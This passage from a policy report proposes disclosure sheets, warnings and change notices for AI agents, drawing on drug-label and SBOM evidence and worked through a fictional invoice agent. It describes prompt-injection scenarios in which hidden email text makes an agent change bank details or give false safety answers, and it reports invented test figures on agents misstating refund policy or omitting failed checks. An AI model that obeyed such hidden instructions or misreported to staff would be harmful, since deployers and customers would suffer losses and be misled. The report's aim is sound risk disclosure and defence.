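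The stronger defence of the presumption is that it only settles who must bring evidence, so it can be a sound rule even if it is a poor predictor of whether people follow warnings. A weaker defence is that it covers only adequate warnings, and that a label so many doctors ignored was perhaps inadequate. This has some merit, but the argument becomes circular if only warnings that people follow count as adequate.

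The studies raise a similar doubt about the learned intermediary rule. The doctors who prescribed cisapride with a forbidden medicine were the people the rule relies on to protect patients. A vendor that warns only the deployer should not assume that the warning will keep the deployer's customers safe.

### Rules for wording and placement

**Warnings should name the action.** A warning should tell an administrator what to do, such as "keep the permission to edit supplier records switched off", and not just "be aware of prompt injection". Morrow and colleagues cite a British review by Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK*, in which messages that recommended a change of practice shifted prescribing by 34% and messages to "be aware" of a risk shifted it by 11%. In their own data, they found an average fall of 11.1% after advisories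 with explicit advice and 4.0% after the others, but only five advisories were in the first group and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). A study of Scottish prescribing data, *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, compared two warnings from UK regulators about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia. It found stronger evidence for an effect from the 2004 warning than from the 2009 one, and its conclusions favour stating clearly what prescribers should do. Specific instructions can still fail, as troglitazone's did, because busy people had to repeat a task every month.

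**The top level should be short.** The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies compared doctors who saw a few boxed warnings with doctors who saw many. The override figures suggest that readers stop distinguishing between warnings when there are many. Shanmugam and colleagues also mention that prescribing of fluoroquinolone antibiotics fell after an early warning but not after a later one, though the two warnings concerned different dangers. The FDA's criteria would suit an agent fairly well. A risk belongs at the top if the loss could be severe and the deployer can help prevent or reduce it, or if the vendor forbids a use. For the invoice agent, that might leave three warnings: changed bank details, false safety advice to customers, and payments without approval. The other risks can go in the numbered sections.

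**Vendors should give numbers with a comparator.** In the antidepressant trials, about 4% of young people on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. "Twice the risk" and "two more in a hundred" are both accurate, but Fornaro and colleagues argue that the relative figure makes the danger look larger. An agent's attack rate also needs a comparator, such as the rate with a permission switched off or the error rate of clerks doing the same work. Trial evidence supports this rule only for improving understanding, so a number should accompany an instruction rather than replace it.

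**Vendors should show a warning when someone is making the decision it concerns.** The alert trials support this, though their results were modest and uneven. An administrator should see the payment warning on the screen where they allow the agent to make payments, but need not see it again every morning. A clerk who sees the same message with every invoice will soon click through it.

**Where the stakes are high, a warning should come with a required step.** This approach has the strongest evidence of all, but also the strongest side effects. Health authorities in the Spanish region of Valencia tried to reduce the use of fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for pain it was not approved to treat. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* reports that a safety warning had little apparent effect, while extra hurdles to prescribing steadily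 cut use. Prescriptions gradually recovered after the authorities removed the hurdles. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* reports a similar pattern in Tenerife, where the first alert had a limited effect and stricter measures had an immediate one.

A required step can change behaviour without improving the outcome. Certain anaemia drugs raise the risk of blood clots and death in cancer patients, and from 2010 an FDA programme required patients to consent to those risks. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that veterans' doctors then started treatment only at much lower blood counts, but clots and deaths did not fall. Few veterans still received the drugs by then, so there was little harm left for the programme to prevent. A vendor should reserve required steps for actions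 that could cause losses the firm cannot easily reverse, and offer a quick way through for legitimate work, to avoid repeating the delays in Strom's trial.

Put together, the rules might produce a warning like this for the invoice agent, with invented figures:

> **WARNING: EMAILS CAN CHANGE SUPPLIERS' BANK DETAILS**
> Keep "Edit supplier records" off. If you turn it on, assign a clerk to phone the supplier, on a number already in your files, before any change takes effect. In tests, hidden text in emails caused the agent to change bank details in 6 of 60 scenarios with this permission on and in 0 of 60 with it off. With it off, the agent can still read invoices and propose payments to existing accounts. See section 4 for the test conditions.

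The fourth sentence of that text matters because it tells the firm which uses remain reasonable. A similar sentence in the drug warnings might have kept some smokers and depressed teenagers from going without a treatment that could have helped them.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Every warning about an agent needs a version and a date, and the vendor has to withdraw it when it no longer applies. A montelukast tablet made this year is chemically the same as one made in 1998, so the FDA could watch the drug for two decades before deciding on a boxed warning. An agent may have a new model next month, and a warning based on the old one could then overstate or understate the risk. The boxed warning on varenicline stayed for more than seven years, and a similar delay would span many generations of an agent.

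Drug makers must also run controlled trials and get FDA approval for the label, whereas agent vendors test their own products and write their own warnings. A doctor can infer from a boxed warning that an outside body considers the danger serious, and can compare two drugs' labels section by section. A firm reading an agent vendor's warning can do neither, and may even mistake the most candid vendor for the one with the most dangerous product.

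Warnings about AI agents also differ from drug labels because attackers can use them. Describing a side effect on a label does not make it more common, but a fraudster who reads that an agent follows instructions hidden in PDF attachments will send it such attachments. Vendors can publish the danger and the remedy without including the wording of the attacks that worked.

A firm can follow through on a warning much more easily than a doctor can, because it may only have to act once. If it accepts a warning about bank details, it can switch off one permission, and the software then applies that decision to every invoice. A doctor who accepts that a patient needs monthly liver tests has to remember them every month, and the troglitazone figures show that doctors did the first test more reliably than the later ones. The closest medical equivalents to switching off a permission are the blocked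 order in Strom's trial and the pharmacy that will not dispense a drug without a test result.

The vendor can go further and ship the agent with the safe setting already on. Suppose 1,000 firms would each suffer two successful attacks a year without the setting, and the setting would stop them all. If a warning persuades 30% of the firms to turn it on, 600 of the 2,000 attacks are prevented. If the setting is on by default and 10% of the firms turn it off, 1,800 are prevented. These percentages are invented, but the drug studies suggest that 30% is optimistic for a warning alone.

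Settings cannot replace every warning. Some safeguards still depend on a person's judgement, and a clerk who approves 80 proposals a day is in the same position as a doctor who faces 80 alerts. The vendor also cannot know whether a firm that switches a safeguard off has a good reason. But it can count how many firms change a setting within a week of a warning, at least where it hosts the agent and its contracts allow it to look. It could also send two versions of a warning to randomly chosen groups of deployers and keep the one that more of them act on, whereas the FDA would need years to arrange such a trial with doctors.

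## What software component lists show about keeping disclosures current

A warning about an agent can become wrong when the vendor changes the agent. Buyers of ordinary software have a related problem. Most programs contain components that the seller did not write, and a security flaw can turn up in any of them years after the sale. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of those components, helps buyers quickly find out whether a new flaw affects them. Governments have promoted these lists since 2021. Many companies now produce them, but the lists are often incomplete, and the limited evidence suggests that few recipients use them.

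### From a new flaw to an affected product

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner bodies, sets out 17 fields for a software component list. Eight describe a component: its name, producer, version, licence, identifiers, relationship to other components, hash, and the method used to calculate the hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The other nine describe the list itself, including its author, its date and the tool that generated it.

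Suppose the invoice agent's harness uses a free component to open PDF files. The list should then work like this:

1. A researcher discovers that a malicious file can take over version 2.3 of the PDF component, and a public database records the flaw.
2. The firm's security software searches all its SBOMs for that component and version.
3. It finds them in the invoice agent and two other products.
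4. The firm asks the three vendors for a fix and disconnects the most exposed product until it arrives.

CISA also wants lists to be complete enough that a buyer can conclude a flaw does not affect a product if the flawed component is not on its list. This standard is demanding because one omission can falsely reassure the buyer.

A product may also contain a flawed component without being at risk, for example because the harness never uses the faulty function. In a companion document called a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), the vendor marks each flaw as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) puts the share of component flaws that attackers can exploit at 3–5%, so an accurate VEX could spare buyers from investigating most flaws. But a "not affected" status is usually the vendor's judgement of its own product.

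### US policy and the rescission of January 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 made SBOMs part of federal policy on software security, and the Commerce Department published the first minimum elements, with seven data fields, that July. According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, a September 2022 memorandum (M-22-18) required agencies to obtain an attestation, a statement by the software's producer that it follows federal guidance on secure development, but made asking for an SBOM optional. A standard attestation form followed in March 2024.

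On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office used memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, to withdraw the attestation requirement. Vought (2026), the office's director, called the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software, and they may write contracts requiring a producer to supply a current SBOM on request. For cloud platforms, the contract should specify an SBOM for the software in live use. A similar clause would suit buyers of agents, since a list for a vendor's test copy may not match the agent they use.

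The best evidence for and against this decision comes from a meeting six months earlier, in July 2025, between researchers and 12 staff from six US agencies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports what the staff said, and some of it supports Vought. Earlier industry meetings had found that companies treated SBOM requirements as a formality, and a participant compared attestations to a clean kitchen, which can still produce dangerous food.

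But the staff also described vendors who sent partial lists or admitted using open-source software without naming it. These vendors argued that agencies could not force them to provide a full SBOM without a direct government requirement. One participant had used their agency's size to overcome this resistance, but smaller agencies don't have that leverage. M-26-05 leaves agencies to rely on the kind of request these vendors were already refusing.

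Large buyers may be able to negotiate adequate disclosures themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advised companies seeking work on Golden Dome, the US missile-defence programme, to prepare detailed component lists for their whole supply chain. A firm buying an invoice agent has far less bargaining power. Vought's criticism of attestations is fair, but it supports requiring information about the product itself more than it supports leaving each buyer to negotiate.

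### Europe and medical devices

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM, covering at least a product's top-level components, before selling software or connected devices. They must include the SBOM in their technical documentation, which authorities can demand, but they need not give it to customers. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must also report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and inform affected users. An agent sold purely as an online service may fall outside the act, which covers products and the remote processing they depend on.

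US law on medical devices is similar. Since 29 March 2023, a company applying to market a device that can connect to the internet has had to give the FDA an SBOM and a plan for handling flaws discovered later.

Both laws forbid a company from selling the product without a list. But the list goes first to a regulator, and a hospital or an accounts department may still have to ask for its own copy.

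### How complete the lists are

Companies usually generate SBOMs automatically, and the result depends heavily on the tool. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three popular tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared each SBOM with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every component installed.

| Tool | Share of JavaScript components listed | Share of Rust components listed |
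|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

Most of the gap in JavaScript arises because Syft and Trivy usually leave out components used only during development, while cdxgen includes them. Either choice can be reasonable, but a buyer comparing two vendors' lists might assume the shorter one describes a simpler product. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists. By CISA's standard, a buyer could read an empty list as proof that no known flaw affects the product.

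Larger samples show the same disagreement. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used six tools to generate 55,444 SBOMs from 3,287 projects. The tools' average agreement on packages ranged from 7.84% to 12.77% across programming languages. After a year of updates, the tools' results also differed from those of their earlier versions. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) examined SBOMs that GitHub had generated for 10,000 projects. None fully met the 2021 minimum elements, because all lacked the supplier's name.

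Tools that automatically report which flaws affect a product also give inconsistent results. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) ran seven of them on the same 48 software containers. Their totals ranged from 191 flaws to 18,680. The two most similar tools shared 69% of their findings, and no group of five shared more than 3.4%. Differences in the flaw databases the tools used explained more of this disagreement than any other factor tested.

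This disagreement also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) points out that a producer can plausibly blame a missing component on its tool. CISA's guidance does not resolve this because it does not cover checks of accuracy and completeness, as TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* noted.

### Whether anyone uses them

Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing SBOMs or planning to. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) found much lower adoption in interviews with 61 staff at nine companies. It scored each company on 73 security tasks, in steps of 0.25 from 0 for no sign of the task to 1 for full adoption. Delivering SBOMs averaged 0.19. Using the SBOMs they received averaged 0.03, which would result if one company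 had an early pilot and the other eight had nothing.

The interviews date from 2022 and 2023, and use of the lists has probably grown since. But the researchers had chosen companies with mature security teams, so ordinary buyers were unlikely to be using the lists more. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) summarises an industry meeting in September 2024 at which practitioners still had no clear way of using the lists they received. They also reported that some vendors supplied a list for the original product but not for its updates.

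A component list does not ensure that anyone fixes the flaws it reveals. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) found that severe flaws in listed components remained unpatched for several months. Federal staff told Hamer and colleagues that they wanted "continuous" software bills of materials (SBOMs), which would update automatically as the software changed, but regarded them as a dream.

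As with software component lists, agent vendors need a common definition of what belongs on a disclosure list before two lists can be compared. They should also send the information in a form that a deployer's existing software can check, because few people will read it line by line.

### Component lists for AI systems

G7 cybersecurity agencies outlined a component list for AI in June 2025, in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 elements in seven groups, covering the list itself and the system's overall details, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. These elements supplement the ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary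 but could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act.

Tools for producing and using such lists are at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) mentions open-source work within OWASP, a software-security foundation. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* describes software that links an AI component list to VEX statements, and reports that the software processed flaws ten times as fast as manual assessment.

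The G7 elements and the ordinary SBOM together cover most parts of the invoice agent:

| Part | What a list can record | What the firm still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, version, date, any fallback model | How often it misreads an invoice |
| Harness | Version, software components, effort setting | How its instructions affect answers about refunds |
| Tools | Name, version, whether each can read or write | When the agent will choose to use them |
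| Connected services | Which outside services exchange data with the agent | What a hostile message from one could make it do |
| Safeguards | Name, version, whether they are on | What share of attacks they stop |

The working group also considered listing how much autonomy a system has, which would help a buyer judge how much damage a successful attack could do. It decided not to make autonomy a separate element, partly because countries may handle it differently, for example through safety rules. This is unfortunate for deployers of agents, because an entry such as "may pay up to $50,000 without approval" would be one of the most useful on the list.

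### Why a list of parts does not reveal behaviour

An SBOM search works because products inherit the flaws of their components. If version 2.3 of the PDF component has a flaw, so does every product containing that version, though some may never use the faulty part.

An agent's tendency to follow hidden instructions depends on the combination of its model, its harness's instructions, its safeguards and the kind of text it reads. Two vendors could list the same model, tools and filters, yet one vendor's agent might follow text in an invoice's footer far more often because of one careless sentence in its harness's instructions.

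Weakness to prompt injection is also a matter of degree. A VEX can state whether a flaw affects a product, but for prompt injection the firm needs an attack success rate. The G7 list can include such results under "security metrics", but it does not specify which tests to run.

A component list is still useful for agents because it can show which product a test result describes. If the vendor records the full list with each result, anyone can compare it with the current list and see whether the tested agent is the one now in use.

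Rented models complicate this comparison. The G7 elements include a hash of the model file, which would reveal any change to it. But a vendor that reaches the model over the internet never has the file and must enter "unknown". If the developer changed the model without changing its name, the list would stay the same. The vendor can check for such changes by running the same 200 test invoices through the agent every night. At 95% accuracy, the agent gets about 190 right, and that number should typically vary by no more than about three by chance. A fall to 180 would be a strong sign that something had changed.

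### Rules for versions and change notices

A yearly disclosure would be out of date most of the time. If a vendor changes the model four times a year, the harness twelve times and the safeguards four times, that makes 20 changes a year, or one every 18 days on average. CISA's rule for software component lists (SBOMs) is a better example to follow. Every new version of the software gets a new list, and the list's author issues a revised one after discovering an error, even if the software has not changed.

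A vendor should therefore give each combination of model, settings, harness and safeguards its own version number, and print that number beside every test result. A description such as "runs on the latest model" doesn't identify which combination was tested. The vendor should also keep old disclosures available, because a firm investigating a false payment made in March needs to know what the vendor had told it by then.

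When the vendor has no current result, it should explain why. CISA distinguishes information the author does not know from information the author is withholding. Disclosures about agents need a third label, "not yet tested on this version", because the vendor will often not have had time to test an agent just after changing it.

Sending an administrator 20 notices a year would risk the alert fatigue found among doctors. The vendor can instead record every change in a machine-readable log and send notices only for those that make something in the disclosure untrue. A new button colour belongs only in the log. A new model, a weaker filter or a connector that can now write records calls for a notice, because the firm may have set permissions or approval rules based on the old facts. Colorado's duty to notify deployers similarly covers material updates. Notice of a planned change should arrive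 early enough for the firm to act, and notice of an emergency change should arrive with the change. These notices may also help the vendor meet its duty to warn after a sale.

A vendor cannot keep its disclosures current if it learns of model changes late, so its contract with the model's developer should require advance notice of new versions, retirements and changes to safeguards.

### A model swap overnight

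Suppose the vendor moves the invoice agent from Model A to Model B at 02:00 on Tuesday 9 March 2027. The harness, its instructions, the tools and the filters stay the same. Only the model entries in the component list change, but many of the disclosure's statements lapse. The figures below are invented, and some come from earlier examples.

| Statement in the old disclosure | After the swap |
|---|---|
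| 950 of 1,000 test invoices processed correctly | Lapses |
| Hidden text changed bank details in 6 of 60 scenarios with "Edit supplier records" on | Lapses |
| The same attacks worked in 0 of 60 scenarios with the permission off | Holds if the accounting system itself blocks the edit; lapses if the model merely has an instruction not to edit |
| Refund policy misstated in 9 of 600 chats | Lapses |
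| The payment system releases no money without a clerk's approval | Holds |
| The harness contains no instruction to favour a product | Holds, unless the vendor rewrote the instructions to suit Model B |
| Two incidents in the past year | Still true, but both involved Model A |

The statements that still apply after a model swap mostly describe limits that other software enforces, while those that no longer apply describe the model's choices. A firm that relies mainly on enforced limits therefore has less to reconsider after each swap.

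A swap can be unsafe even if the new model is more accurate on average. Suppose the vendor reruns the 1,000 invoices and Model B gets 960 right. It may have corrected 40 of Model A's errors and made 30 new ones. If the new errors are all on foreign-currency invoices, where the clerks had learned to trust the model, the firm could lose more money than before. The vendor should report how many errors were corrected and how many are new, and describe the new ones.

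With a planned swap, the vendor would run these tests first and tell the firm's administrator perhaps 30 days ahead, which leaves time to try Model B on a month-end batch. If an outage or a security flaw forces an immediate swap, the notice has to go out at 02:00, before any results exist:

> **CHANGE NOTICE: NEW MODEL SINCE 02:00 ON 9 MARCH**
> The invoice agent now runs on Model B. Our figures for invoice accuracy, hidden instructions and refund answers describe Model A and no longer apply. We will send new figures by 16 March. Until then, keep "Edit supplier records" off, have a clerk check every payment proposal in full, and send refund questions to your staff. The agent can still read invoices and propose payments to existing accounts.

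The administrator then has to tell the clerks before they approve the first batch on Tuesday morning, and the customer-service team before the chat opens. Customers don't need to be told about the swap itself unless it makes something the firm has told them untrue, such as which company processes their messages.

The firm can also gather its own evidence. At 80 proposals a day, the clerks can check 300 in about four working days. If they find no serious errors in those 300, the true rate of serious errors on such invoices is probably below 1%, and the firm might go back to checking only large payments and new suppliers. But these checks do not cover attacks, so the permission to edit supplier records should stay off at least until the vendor's new attack results arrive.

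## A proposed disclosure standard and a worked example

A deployer could learn much of what it needs to know about an agent by reading system cards, contracts and release notes and by questioning the vendor, but few have the time. The disclosure sheet would put this information in one document that the vendor gives every deployer. The sheet is this report's own proposal, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it.

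Each sheet covers one version of one product, with its default settings and any others the vendor tested. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, would start from the deployment instead. They point out that an agent with read-only access in a test environment carries a different risk from the same product with live credentials. The firm should write down its own set-up, but it needs the vendor's results to judge that set-up. Hsu and colleagues accept a vendor's assessment as evidence.

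### Four layers

1. **One page of warnings.** Each warning names a setting to change or a check to make, because doctors responded more to messages that recommended a change than to messages that asked them to be aware of a risk. The page has room for only a few warnings, since readers stop distinguishing between many.
2. **A table of test results.** Each result comes with its test conditions, because the same model produced attack success rates from 0% to 32.5% under different ones.
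3. **A machine-readable component file.** This file lists the model, settings, harness, tools and safeguards, so that the firm's software can check that the tested agent is the one now running.
4. **Change notices.** The vendor sends one whenever a change makes a statement in the sheet untrue, because replacing the model can invalidate most of the results overnight.

### The twelve fields

| Field | Required content | Unit | Evasive answer |
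|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended and excluded uses | Tasks the vendor supports, advises against or forbids | Named tasks, each with a result or "not tested" | "Automates your finance operations" |
| 2. Version and components | Model, effort setting, harness, tools and safeguards | One version number for the combination, with a date | "Runs on the latest model" |
| 3. Reliability | Success on each task, success in every one of five runs, and a few failures in full | Successes out of attempts | "90% accuracy in internal testing" |
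| 4. Unprompted harmful actions | Unauthorised payments, messages, deletions and data transfers with no attacker present | Harmful outcomes out of test tasks, by kind | "Far fewer errors than our last version" |
| 5. Resistance to outsiders | For each surface: type of attacker, attempts allowed, results with and without safeguards, and results for plain forgeries | Scenarios broken and attempts that succeeded, each with its total | "99% robust" |
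| 6. Manipulation of people | False statements to customers, steering, and false reports to staff, with and without a sales instruction | Bad replies or reports out of those tested | "Manipulation risk: low" |
| 7. Safeguards by product | Protections in this deployer's edition, and whether software enforces them | On, off or unavailable, for each edition | "Enterprise-grade protection" |
| 8. Hidden limits and fallbacks | What triggers a limit, what the agent then does, and which model takes over | Share of ordinary tasks affected | "We may adjust responses for safety" |
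| 9. Required deployer controls | Settings and human checks on which the results depend | Named action, who does it and how often | "Use appropriate human oversight" |
| 10. Incidents | What the agent did, its version and safeguards, the harm and the fix | Incidents per year, with the number of firms using the agent | "No known incidents" |
| 11. Outside testing | Who tested what, who paid, and whether the tester could publish freely | Fields covered, with dates | "Independently validated" |
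| 12. Date of expiry | When the results lapse, and which changes end them sooner | A date and a list of changes | "Updated regularly" |

Some of these evasions closely follow real ones. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 fact sheets that vendors completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The form has 23 open questions. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test data. Another, asked about poor operating conditions, replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". Of the 21 vendors that reported no performance results, 18 still mentioned some way of measuring performance.

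A text box lets vendors leave out the two counts, whereas a field that requires them makes the omission obvious. Fixed units also let buyers compare products. In spring 2026, VentureBeat looked at OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 and Anthropic's 31.5% attack success rate in a browser and found that the two were not comparable. OpenAI had tested known attacks on connections to other applications, while Anthropic's attackers adapted to the model.

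**Fields 3 to 6** require tests. The repeated runs in field 3 show whether errors are scattered or recur on the same invoices, which an average would not show. Fields 4 and 5 separate the harm an agent does unprompted from its resistance to attack. Field 6 compares results with and without a sales instruction because the instruction made a large difference in the book experiment.

**Field 7** refers to the deployer's own edition because a vendor can sell the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells one model as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1. It also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's chat product, which adds safety instructions, than through the API without them. Like *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents, the field separates software limits from written instructions. In interviews for *Agentic Explainability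 at Scale* (2026), practitioners asked for evidence of "least privilege", meaning that an agent can reach only the data and tools it needs. The vendor can supply part of that evidence by listing the minimum permissions each task needs.

**Field 8** needs a rate for the deployer's kind of work, because an overall average can hide a large effect on a few customers. Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage of its card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If those organisations sent average amounts of traffic, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of their requests.

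Vendors could use **Field 9** to shift work onto customers. The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility that developers, deployers, tool providers and users share, which is reasonable but lets each of them hold the others responsible. The vendor must therefore link every required control to the test result that depends on it. If the vendor requires human approval, it must also state what the approver sees, because a clerk who sees only "Approve payment?" can't check much.

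**Fields 10 to 12** help the reader decide how far to trust the rest of the sheet. The sheet expires after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor makes a listed change. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same interval for reporting benchmark scores of models that developers use internally. The list of changes comes from Hsu and colleagues, whose profiles expire when, for example, the agent gains a more consequential kind of action or loses a critical control.

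### "Not tested" as an answer

Every answer in the sheet carries one of five labels:

- **Tested:** the vendor or an outside tester has a result for this version.
- **Not tested:** nobody has a result for this version, as far as the vendor knows.
- **Unknown:** the vendor lacks the information and names the company that should have it.
- **Withheld:** the vendor has the information and explains who may see it.
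- **Not applicable:** the vendor gives the reason.

For fields that need no test, such as the list of safeguards, the vendor replaces "tested" with the source of the answer, for example the product's configuration or a manager's statement. Hsu and colleagues also require a source for each field, and they allow "absent" as an entry. Staufer and colleagues use "None" when they confirmed that a feature was absent and "None found" when they found no public information.

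Under the proposed standard, a blank would count as an evasive answer. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 461,000 model cards from Hugging Face. Of these, 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, but in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's request for details in place. Counting headings would therefore have suggested far more disclosure than there was.

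Allowing vendors to write "not tested" is better than requiring a number in every field. If a number were required, a vendor short of time might run a weak test or copy the model developer's figures, and the buyer could not tell. However, a vendor could write "not tested" in every field, so the first page must list the main gaps and state how many rows have results. Writing "not tested" also gives the vendor little legal protection, since American courts may treat a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have shown.

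### A filled-in sheet for the invoice agent

The vendor, the product and its results are fictional. A dagger (†) marks each invented figure, version number or date.

> **INVOICE AGENT, VERSION 4.2†**
> Issued 1 February 2027†. Expires 2 May 2027†, or sooner if we change the model, instructions, tools or safeguards.
>
> **Use it to** read invoices, propose payments to existing accounts and answer questions about orders. **Do not use it to** judge customers' credit or give safety advice.
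>
> **WARNING 1: EMAILS CAN CHANGE SUPPLIERS' BANK DETAILS**
> Keep "Edit supplier records" off. If you turn it on, have a clerk phone the supplier, on a number already in your files, before any change takes effect. Hidden text changed bank details in 6 of 60† scenarios with the setting on and 0 of 60† with it off.
>
> **WARNING 2: THE AGENT CAN ACCEPT FORGED INVOICES**
> Keep "Pay without approval" off. Have a clerk match each proposal to a purchase order. The agent proposed paying 14 of 100† forged invoices.
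>
> **WARNING 3: STRANGERS' EMAILS CAN CHANGE SAFETY ANSWERS**
> Turn on "Send safety questions to staff". With it off, hidden text led to a false safety answer in 3 of 100† scenarios.
>
> **With these settings,** the agent can still do everything listed under "Use it to".
>
> **Not tested:** the fallback model, steering towards promoted products, customers in financial difficulty, and languages other than English. We have results for 12 of the 16 rows in the table.
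>
> **Incidents:** 2† in the past 12† months, among 400† firms.

The table below shows results from tests in January 2027†, with safeguards on unless noted in the row. In the tests on bank details, an adaptive attacker had 20† attempts at each scenario. The third column gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate, which accounts only for chance in the sample.

| Test | Result | Plausible true rate | Tester |
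|---|---|---|---|
| Agent processes an invoice correctly in one run | 950 of 1,000† | 93% to 96%† | Vendor |
| Agent gets the same invoice right in all five† runs | 920 of 1,000† | 90% to 94%† | Vendor |
| Agent attempts an unauthorised payment with no attacker present | 12 of 400† | 2% to 5%† | Vendor |
| Email: hidden text changes bank details, "Edit supplier records" on | 6 of 60† scenarios; 31 of 1,200† attempts | 4% to 21%† of scenarios | Outside laboratory |
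| Same attacks, safeguards off | 15 of 60† scenarios; 110 of 1,200† attempts | 15% to 38%† of scenarios | Outside laboratory |
| Same attacks, safeguards on, "Edit supplier records" off | 0 of 60† scenarios; 0 of 1,200† attempts | Up to 5%† of scenarios | Outside laboratory |
| Email: agent proposes paying a forged invoice with no hidden text | 14 of 100† | 8% to 22%† | Vendor |
| Customer chat: hidden text in an email causes a false safety answer | 3 of 100† | 1% to 9%† | Vendor |
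| Safeguards block a legitimate email | 18 of 1,000† | 1% to 3%† | Vendor |
| Agent misstates the refund policy, with an instruction to limit refunds | 9 of 600† | 1% to 3%† | Vendor |
| Same test without the instruction | 2 of 600† | 0% to 1%† | Vendor |
| Agent does not mention that a supplier check failed | 4 of 200† | 1% to 5%† | Vendor |
| Agent steers customers towards promoted products | Not tested | – | – |
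| Fallback model, all tests above | Not tested | – | – |
| Customers in financial difficulty | Not tested | – | – |
| Languages other than English | Not tested | – | – |

Forged invoices succeeded more often than hidden instructions did, so the firm's clerks need to check purchase orders even if the firm never lets the agent edit a record. The agent gave more false answers when instructed to limit refunds, which is a reason to leave that instruction out. If some customers write in Polish, the firm should send their messages to staff or run its own test in Polish before letting the agent answer them.

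The result of zero with "Edit supplier records" turned off is more trustworthy if the accounting system itself blocks the edit, and the vendor must state in field 7 whether it does.

### What the sheet takes from existing templates

Model cards, which date from 2019, are short documents about a trained model, and the sheet's field on intended and excluded uses comes from them. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 26 sets of ethical guidelines and found that the cards mostly covered capabilities and reliability but rarely explained defences against outside threats. Rao and colleagues found that developers and academic researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, although malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of real incidents in their data. The sheet therefore gives manipulation two of its twelve fields.

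System cards come closer because they also cover safeguards, and the sheet follows Anthropic in reporting prompt injection separately for each surface. But system cards can run to hundreds of pages, and they mostly describe the developer's own model and products. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes a complaint that many developers focus on the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of agents built on it. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of 30 products.

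The AI Agent Index has an "agent card" for each product, with 45 fields that include approval requirements, emergency stops and known incidents. The proposed disclosure sheet follows the Index in covering the whole agent. The Index researchers filled in the cards from public information and did not test the agents, so the cards do not include failure rates that vendors have not published.

The Agent2Agent protocol uses the name "agent card" for a different document, a file that describes to other software what an agent can do and how to contact it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) warns that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about capabilities, or text meant to influence the agent that reads it. The component file should also carry a signature, but a signature proves only who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since.

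Several recent proposals make such documents easier for software to check. *AgentFacts* (2025) sets out standard data fields for an agent's model version, known limitations and safety evaluations. *Position* (2026) calls for AI "nutrition labels", modeled on software component lists, that purchasing software could compare. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds a log of numbered hazards and a dated history of fixes. In its example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by mentioning celebrities. The company gives the hazard a number, strengthens a filter and publishes a new version of the card. Field 10 and the change notices use the same method so a firm can match an incident to its fix.

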